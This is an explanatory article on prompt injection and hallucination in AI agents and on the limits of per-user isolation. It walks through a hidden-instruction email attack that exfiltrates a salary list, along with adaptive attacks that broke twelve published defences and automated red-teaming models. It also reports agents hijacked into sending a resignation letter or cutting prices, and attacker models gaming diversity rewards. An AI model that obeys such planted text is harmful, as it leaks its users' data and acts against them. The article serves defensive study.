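# Prompt injection and hallucination in deployed language models, and how far per-user isolation contains them

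## What prompt injection, hallucination and per-user isolation are

Prompt injection and hallucination are two failures of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants. A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on large text collections and then train it further to follow instructions. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Hallucination, which does not require an attacker, is output that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source.

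Both failures matter more once a company connects the model to mailboxes, files or payment systems. A language model that has such tools and acts over several steps is called an agent. Per-user isolation is one proposal for limiting the damage. It gives each user's agent its own process, files, memory and credentials, so that one user's agent cannot reach another's.

### How a deployed model reads and acts

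A deployed model works from its context window, which is all the text it reads at once. The user's question is often a small part of that text, which also includes the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or tool results the application has fetched. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives all of this as one continuous stream of tokens.

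Special markers divide the stream into roles. Ye and colleagues work with five: system (the developer's instructions), user, the model's own reasoning, assistant (the model's answers) and tool (material from outside, such as a web page). Each role has a privilege, which is how much authority its text should have. System text outranks the user's messages. The model should use tool output to inform its answer but never follow instructions in it. Whether the model follows these rules depends on its training.

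The model's output is text as well. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, an application sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The list goes into the system message and takes up room in the context window. The model then produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. Only the application's code can carry out the request. It then adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model answers without another tool call. One code sample in the guide includes a function that sends email, and runs it as soon as the model's output names it. A developer who wants a person to approve each message has to add that step.

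### An email assistant, and two ways it fails

Suppose an assistant handles mail for Anna, who runs the office of a small company. It has tools to read a message, search her files, save a draft and send mail. Marek, a supplier, has written to ask when the company will pay his invoice, and Anna asks the assistant to draft a reply.

1. The application joins the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and Anna's request, and sends them to the model.
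2. The model outputs a call to read Marek's message. The application fetches the message and adds it to the context.
3. The model outputs a search for Marek's contract. The application adds the contract, which sets payment at 30 days from the invoice.
4. The model outputs a call that saves a draft promising payment within 30 days.
5. The model outputs a short note to Anna that the draft is ready.

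From step 2 onwards, Marek's words are in the same context as Anna's and the developer's. Suppose his message ends with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to find the salary list, send it to an outside address and leave this out of the note to Anna. Anna can't see the instruction, but the model reads it. If the model follows it, it produces an ordinary tool call, with a real file and a working address, and the application runs it. Anna still gets a correct draft about the invoice, while the salary list goes to a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a similar example, in which an attacker emails the assistant and claims that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded.

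Now suppose Marek's message is honest and the assistant finds the right contract. The model drafts a reply that promises payment within 60 days, which contradicts the contract, and mentions a 2% discount for paying early, which has no basis in anything the assistant read. Both are hallucinations, and they look just like correct statements. Anna may notice them if she remembers the contract or opens it again.

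If the assistant sends its replies without her, Marek has a written commitment from her company. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), points out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. The error can also enter a tool call and carry over into later steps.

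### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with OpenAI's GPT-3, had asked the model to translate an English sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions and output "Haha pwned!!", which the model did even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database code into a field such as a username, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own database command and runs it. Developers were similarly building GPT-3 applications by joining their own text to text from users. Later that week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work,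 and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

In these cases the attackers typed into the application themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in material that a model later retrieves for someone else. They built a mock assistant that could search the web, open URLs, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, partly by placing instructions in a web page where visitors would not see them. The planted text steered both systems. These were demonstrations, and the mock assistant handled only prepared content, so the work showed that indirect injection was possible but did not measure how often it succeeds.

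The two forms differ in who writes the text. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the application, as Anna would be if she typed a message designed to make the assistant print the developer's private instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't have to open the application, and the user is normally the victim. Direct injections usually arrive in the user's messages and indirect ones in tool results, but Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website hides a prompt in text that a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the attacker's words arrive as part of the user's message.

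Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though people often use the words interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, and it can't happen unless the two are joined. The salary theft in Anna's mailbox needs no forbidden content, since the assistant is supposed to be able to send files.

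OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Attackers can also combine the two. Greshake and colleagues put jailbreak text inside a planted injection to make Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, and they found that prompts blocked in the chat window got through when they came from a web page. The narrower meaning of prompt injection, which excludes jailbreaking, is more useful for questions about isolation because it depends on whose text reaches whose assistant.

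### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security called this kind of problem a confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

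No access rule failed in this story. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The email assistant is in a similar position. It has Anna's access to her mail and files, but it also reads text from Marek, and its requests reach the mail server as valid requests from Anna's account. Hardy's remedy was to make the program present a specific permission with each request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anything comparable can work inside a language model and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

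### What isolation can separate

"Isolation" can mean several things in an AI service, so a customer who is promised an isolated assistant learns little without knowing what the service separates from what.

| Boundary | What it keeps apart | In the example | Does per-user isolation include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between users | One person's agent, files, memory and credentials from another's | Anna's assistant cannot open the files of Ben, another customer | Yes, by definition |
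| Between sessions | One conversation's context from the next | Marek's hidden line on Monday is absent from the context on Tuesday | No |
| Between applications | One user's mail from her files, calendar or bank | The assistant that reads mail cannot open the salary list | No |
| Around code execution | Programs the agent runs from the rest of the machine and network | A script can reach one folder and no outside address | Often, through a sandbox |

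A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files, programs and network addresses code can reach. Providers often run each user's agent in one, so the same sandbox may both separate users and confine code. It does not limit how the agent uses the tools it has. Anna gave her assistant access to her mail and files so it could use them together, and the injection in the example requires no other access. Users normally share the same model, but each customer has a separate environment around it.

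Memory can carry an attack from one session to the next. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a simple store for notes, and an injection made it save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which made the attack take effect again. All of this happened within one user's data, where separating users has no effect. If a service keeps a common memory for several customers, the separation between users is also at risk. Syed and colleagues list, as an illustrative case, an agent that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session, which would be a failure of per-user isolation in the strict sense.

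### Three kinds of harm

Loss of secrecy means that private data, such as the salary list, reaches someone who should not have it. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for sending such data out. An agent can do this without an email tool, since even a request to read a web page carries information to whoever runs the page. Greshake and colleagues wrote an injection that had Bing Chat coax users into giving their real names, with journalists and whistle-blowers in mind as targets. Bing Chat could then send the name out in a search query or a web address.

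An unauthorised change is one the agent makes without the authority of the person it works for, such as deleting a file, placing an order, sending a message or planting a note in its own memory. A mock assistant built by Greshake and colleagues read the address book and forwarded the injected message to the people in it, as a computer worm would. Measures against data theft can miss this kind of harm. In his series *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) concedes that his well-known rule of thumb against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication covers only data theft.

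False belief means that a person accepts something untrue because the model presented it as fact. An attacker can cause this, as with the wrong summaries from Bing Chat, but a hallucination can also cause it with no attacker involved. Anna, reading a draft with a promise of 60 days, cannot tell from the draft whether the promise came from an attack or a hallucination.

Injection can cause all three harms. Hallucination mostly causes false belief, but it can cause the other two when the output goes into a tool call. For example, an assistant might send a confidential reply to a stranger because it invented an email address, or delete the wrong file because it got the name wrong. Greshake and colleagues also describe attacks on availability, which make an assistant slow or useless and fall outside these three kinds of harm.

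### Removed, made rare or only contained

In 2022, Willison hoped that an interface that takes instructions and data separately, as safe database interfaces do, would eliminate prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. David C also thinks the flaw may never go away completely. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

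Others focus more on making the failure rare. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", but he also set a long-term goal that users should trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The company was working towards this with model training, detection systems and overlapping safeguards. Willison, who quoted the statement in his series, was unconvinced. He argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker keeps trying until something works.

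Hallucination involves no attacker, but it raises the same question of whether better training can eliminate false output, can only make it less frequent, or must leave people and software to catch what remains. Per-user isolation is a form of containment. Its supporters can accept that a model will sometimes follow Marek's hidden line or invent a discount, and still claim that the damage stays inside Anna's account. Even if it does, critics can object that her account already contains the salary list and can send mail, and that whoever reads the draft may believe it.

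## The case that prompt injection cannot be removed from language models

People who want to contain prompt injection usually don't expect to remove it. Willison and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone can remove it from current language models. OpenAI largely agrees, although it sells agents and would gain from promising more. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), prompt injection resembles scams and social engineering on the web and is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

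OpenAI illustrates this with an attack on its Atlas browser agent, which it discovered using a language model trained to find injections. An email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant agent, and it is optimistic about reducing the risk further. But it writes that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Such a guarantee, which databases have against SQL injection, would hold every time, whatever the attacker writes.

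### What a parameterised query guarantees

Suppose Anna's company has a web page where suppliers can look up their invoices. When Marek types his name, the program sends this query to the database:

```sql
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Marek';
```

If the program simply pastes in whatever the visitor typed between the two quotation marks, a visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` produces a different query:

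```sql
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'x' OR '1'='1';
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row and the visitor sees every supplier's invoices.

The cure is a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the name should go:

```sql
SELECT amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?;
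```

The program sends the name separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so it can only compare the name with the entries in the supplier column. If the visitor types the same trick, the database looks for a supplier called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so it also covers tricks nobody has invented yet.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison leads security specialists to expect a similar cure. SQL injection appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them. Better defaults have since made it rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

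### Why a language model has no placeholder

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | developer's instructions, Anna's request, Marek's message)

The commas are there for the reader, but the model receives one sequence, and every part of it can affect the result. A developer can add a sentence telling the model to treat the email as data, but that sentence is just more text in the sequence. Like Marek's hidden line, it makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. David C thinks that training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking the data for it, imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

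Role markers are the most developed attempt to do this. They come with a ranking of roles called an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and others proposed in 2024. Training on conflicts between roles gives the model a tendency to prefer the higher role, which it has to extend from the examples it saw to texts it has never seen. A file permission is different because the operating system runs a check each time a program tries to open the file, and no wording in the file can bypass that check. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

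Ye and colleagues studied how role markers affect what happens inside a model. In ordinary training data, the markers match the style of the text, so text marked as the user's tends to look like a question and text marked as reasoning sounds like analysis. To separate marker from style, they took neutral passages from the web, wrapped each one in all five role markers in turn, and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to detect which marker was present. When they applied the probe to injections, they found that models internally represented the planted text as the role it imitated, whatever its markers. An application that strips forged markers from incoming mail would still leave the imitated style, which is hard to remove.

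### When the user wants the assistant to obey a document

A supplier's name never needs to act as a database command, so a database can rule this out without losing any useful function. But a model that ignored every instruction in its data could not do some of the tasks users give it. For example, Anna may ask her assistant to follow the steps in her accountant's email about closing the month, and a programmer may ask an agent to install software according to the instructions that came with it.

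In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier definition, adopted by several benchmarks, under which an injection occurs whenever a data input contains a prompt. They point out that the same order to delete a file may be part of a clean-up the user wanted or an act of sabotage. Under their own definition, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Marek's line about the salary list meets both conditions. If he asks in the same email for the reply to include the purchase order number, following that instruction serves what Anna wanted, so it is not an injection.

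Applying this definition requires knowing which input led to an action, where that input came from and what the user was trying to achieve. Siu and colleagues describe these as oracle functions, idealised tests that specify what information a defence needs, and accept that perfect versions may not exist. An application can record where a text came from, but it has to infer which input led to an action from the workings of a neural network, and what Anna wanted from a request she may have worded loosely.

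Some cases contain no instruction. If Marek writes that his bank account has changed, an assistant that pays invoices has to use that information to do its job, but the message could be fraudulent. Injection here overlaps with the ordinary fraud that also fools office staff, so OpenAI's comparison with scams is fair. Probably no rule about the form of the text could separate true messages of this kind from fraudulent ones.

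### An attempt at a proof

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this reasoning into a theorem. A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In standard models, the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in Marek's email. Using three models' tokenisers, Pant et al. found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in a sample of users' messages.

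Later layers of the model take context into account, so the two uses of "send" come to look different. Pant and colleagues ask how well an ideal observer could tell trusted from untrusted text by these internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical, in which case the observer can only guess, and 1 when they do not overlap. Any overlap leaves some error.

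The proof then adds two steps. The first is that untrusted text must reach the computation that chooses tool calls, because a model that ignored an email could not act on its contents. The second is that an attacker can express the same content in endless wordings and encodings, while training covers a finite number, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

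The theorem has three weaknesses. It assumes the overlap in later layers, which Pant and colleagues support with measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The property they prove unattainable is that decisions such as tool calls and refusals depend on what the untrusted text means and not on how someone encoded it. This is not quite resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would have the property. Finally, the proof concludes that the model fails, but the argument shows only that training cannot guarantee the property.

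The formula also allows the error to be as low as zero. A distance of 0.98 would give an error of 1%. When Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, both refused the harmful request every time.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

How often attacks succeed has to be measured by experiment, and the result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested their defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose search programs that took no account of the defence.

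Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. All of their methods repeat the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising ones.

- Gradient-based search uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures.
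- Genetic search has one language model rewrite earlier attempts while another grades them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to make it do something else. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal, first with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and then with the genetic search. The researchers used 80 scenarios, except with the Protect AI detector, where they left out some that were impossible to complete.

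| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks data off from instructions | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Detector that screens for injections | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
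| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other three injection defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the genetic search reached 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and flags the input if the model fails to repeat the key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time. One successful attack kept the form of the task but redefined its terms, so that a model asked to judge the mood of a text classified it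 as spam or normal instead. Against the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, attack success rates reached 98% and 100%.

In 29 scenarios that both people and the genetic search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Most individual submissions still failed. With Spotlighting in place, fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked. The success rate can therefore be very low per attempt even when every scenario is eventually broken, and an attacker who can keep trying cares about the rate per scenario.

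The experiment favoured the attackers in some ways. They had large computing budgets and saw how the agent responded, and the search against detectors also received each detector's confidence score. Marek would normally see neither the responses nor the scores after emailing Anna, but he could open his own account with the same service and practise there. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks and their failed attempts may reveal them.

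The failure of twelve defences does not prove that every defence would fail. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search in about half the scenarios with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a longer search would have succeeded, but did not show it. They also did not test designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore apply to defences that try to make the model resist injected instructions or to detect malicious text.

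### No guarantee, but perhaps a low rate

The SQL comparison and the theorem both concern guarantees, and neither implies that a large share of attacks must succeed. Security often works without an absolute guarantee. Someone could in principle guess an encryption key, but the search would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues would accept a defence of that strength, but not one that a cluster of ordinary machines can break in 24 hours.

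So a model could remain open to injection in theory while working attacks became too hard to find. In these tests they were easy to find. Successful genetic searches against the undefended models took a median of 13 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. The difference suggests that some models can take more work to attack than others, and rates measured on 2025 models are weak evidence of what later training can achieve.

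Willison's objection that a determined attacker keeps trying still applies when the success rate is low. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the main reason to take the pessimists seriously even if the rate falls a long way. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the agent can do, and it would be too high for an assistant that can send the salary list.

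### Building the separation into the model

The argument that prompt injection cannot be removed also depends on how language models are currently built. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker supplies too much data to a program and the excess runs as code. Ordinary computers still keep code and data in the same memory, but layered defences, including safer programming languages and memory regions from which code cannot run, brought the problem under control over about three decades. This history gives some reason to hope for a technical remedy, though it suggests that one will take a long time.

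In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built a partial separation between instructions and data into existing models. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding, while the same token in data gets a rotated one. The rotation takes the embedding's numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application labels which text is data, and nothing an attacker writes in an email can change that label.

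They applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples containing no attacks. Average attack success was lower on all four tests of indirect injection than for models that had only markers and a written explanation of which text was data. It fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Results varied widely by model. On the second test, attack success fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but barely changed for Llama 2 7B.

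The embeddings seem to be responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave planted instructions the embeddings of real instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed them almost twice as often. But the tests used fixed attacks and a single exchange, so they do not show how well the method would work against the kind of search that broke the 12 defences, or in an agent working over many steps.

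Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem requires. The attacks that still succeed against ASIDE suggest that it doesn't fully provide this separation. In a parameterised query, the database cannot run the name as a command. ASIDE gives the model a label that nobody can forge, but the model still has to learn how to treat text that carries it. An instruction's source also doesn't establish whether Anna wanted the assistant to follow it.

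The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not cover stricter designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or that block untrusted text from the parts of the model that make decisions. But the assistant needs Marek's email to decide which contract to look up, so a complete block would prevent it from doing its job. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* sets the goal of a model that can read untrusted content for information without letting that content change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. In June 2026, the survey still listed this as a direction for research.

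A third kind of design that the theorem doesn't cover leaves the model unchanged and uses separate software to allow or block each tool call. That software could block the salary list from being sent even after the model had followed Marek's instruction and made the tool call to send it.

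## The case that training and filters can make prompt injection rare

Software that blocks harmful tool calls matters less if the model seldom follows Marek's instruction. Developers try to achieve this by training the model on attacks and placing filters around it. Most defenders of this approach do not claim that it is guaranteed to work. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in the general case but writes that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases".

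### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that have worked against it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The developer builds simulated tasks, each with a user's request, an attacker's goal and a set of mock tools. The user might want a reply to a supplier while the attacker wants the salary list.
2. An attacker, usually another language model, writes injections and places them in the emails, web pages or other material the agent will read.
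3. Software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and keeps every injection that worked.
4. The developer trains the agent on these injections until it ignores them and finishes the user's task.

The last step can take several forms. StruQ, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, trains the model to take the action it would have taken if the email had contained no injection. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one serving the user and one serving the attacker, to make the first more likely. With reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and earns a reward when it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

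A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, since the user's own request is harmful. This doesn't work for indirect injection. If Anna's assistant stops whenever an email looks suspicious, the salary list is safe but Marek never gets a reply. He et al. warn that a single reward for the whole task can teach an agent to give up like this, because the reward doesn't show which step went wrong. A fair test therefore also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

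People cannot write enough injections by hand for training, so developers automate the red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. A common method has the attacking model write a group of injections for the same goal. Each gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the training computes

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight injections work, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures each get −0.58. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write injections like the successes and less likely to write ones like the failures.

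### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest training runs of this kind. GPT-Red learns by self-play against a varied group of defending models, which learn at the same time. It earns a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Once the defenders can resist a trick, GPT-Red no longer earns anything from it and has to find another. Each training scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success.

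By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a replica of a public red-teaming competition, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

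OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used its injections to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning. They worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. According to OpenAI, the model did not lose ordinary capabilities or become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

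The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections from the same attacker that supplied the training material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results were worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how Marek's would arrive.

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Training a model on a larger set of successful attacks does not always protect it better. He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. Over the same 560 practice tasks, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. Under the most successful of the three,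 the copy trained on PISmith's larger set failed in 47.5% of test tasks, while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set failed in 27.5%.

He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to mode collapse, in which an attacking model keeps reusing one successful strategy. For example, it may find that agents obey an injection claiming that the user's task is already finished. The hundredth version of this trick earns the same reward as the first. Both tools tried to encourage variety by rewarding differences in wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on another automated attacker, cites RL-Hammer for the finding that attackers tend to game such measures.

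The experiment was small. The two percentages represent 19 and 11 failures in 40 tasks, and by a simple significance test, a gap that large would occur about 6% of the time if the two copies were equally robust. The team found the same pattern in three of the four set-ups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results don't show how much the problem affects the largest models.

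PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, sorts successful attacks into reusable components and gives the attacker an extra reward for a new success that the known components don't explain. The agent then learns to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on the trained agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks. The team had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before training. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

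GPT-Red's design may avoid some of this trouble because the models it attacked learned to resist. PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked a model that did not change, so an attack that worked once kept working. OpenAI expects GPT-Red's approach to produce more diverse attacks, but its announcement includes no measure of how diverse they were.

### Filters before and after the model

A filter is a backup against attacks that the training has not covered. One kind is a text classifier, a program that reads an incoming email and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. Another is a probe on the model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues used such a probe to study roles, and a developer can train a similar one to recognise injections.

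Filters miss some attacks and flag some harmless documents. Suppose ten in every million documents are hostile, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless documents. For every million documents, it will catch nearly all ten hostile ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the application throws out every email the filter flags, Anna will lose real messages from suppliers. A developer can loosen the filter to avoid this, but it will then let more attacks through.

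The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety, includes an example of this trade-off. Anthropic's updated filters raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use than the previous ones. But in a browser test of 389 scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in three scenarios (0.77%) with the new filters and one (0.26%) with the old.

Developers also combine filters. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes two layers. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in auto mode a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. For the attack to succeed, the probes would have to miss Marek's hidden line and the classifier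 would have to miss the email carrying the salary list.

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 1% if their errors were independent, and 10% if they missed the same attacks. Anthropic argues that the layers fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. This is plausible, but some attacks may be hard for both to catch. For example, a request to send a file to a supplier's accountant looks ordinary both as text and as a tool call.

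### Tests of Claude Opus 5

The main public test of Opus 5 grew out of a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, reported the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

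Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. An attack succeeds if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. They removed duplicates from the attacks people submitted and selected 1,130 that worked well across several models. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%, far above its failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections.

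This benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks that participants wrote without Opus 5 in mind. Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be. Anthropic cites their work and adds three tests with adaptive attackers. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and the browser test uses injections by professional red-teamers. The table shows results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, which has the model reason at length before acting. The safeguards are probes in the coding and computer-use tests and auto mode in the browser test.

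| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
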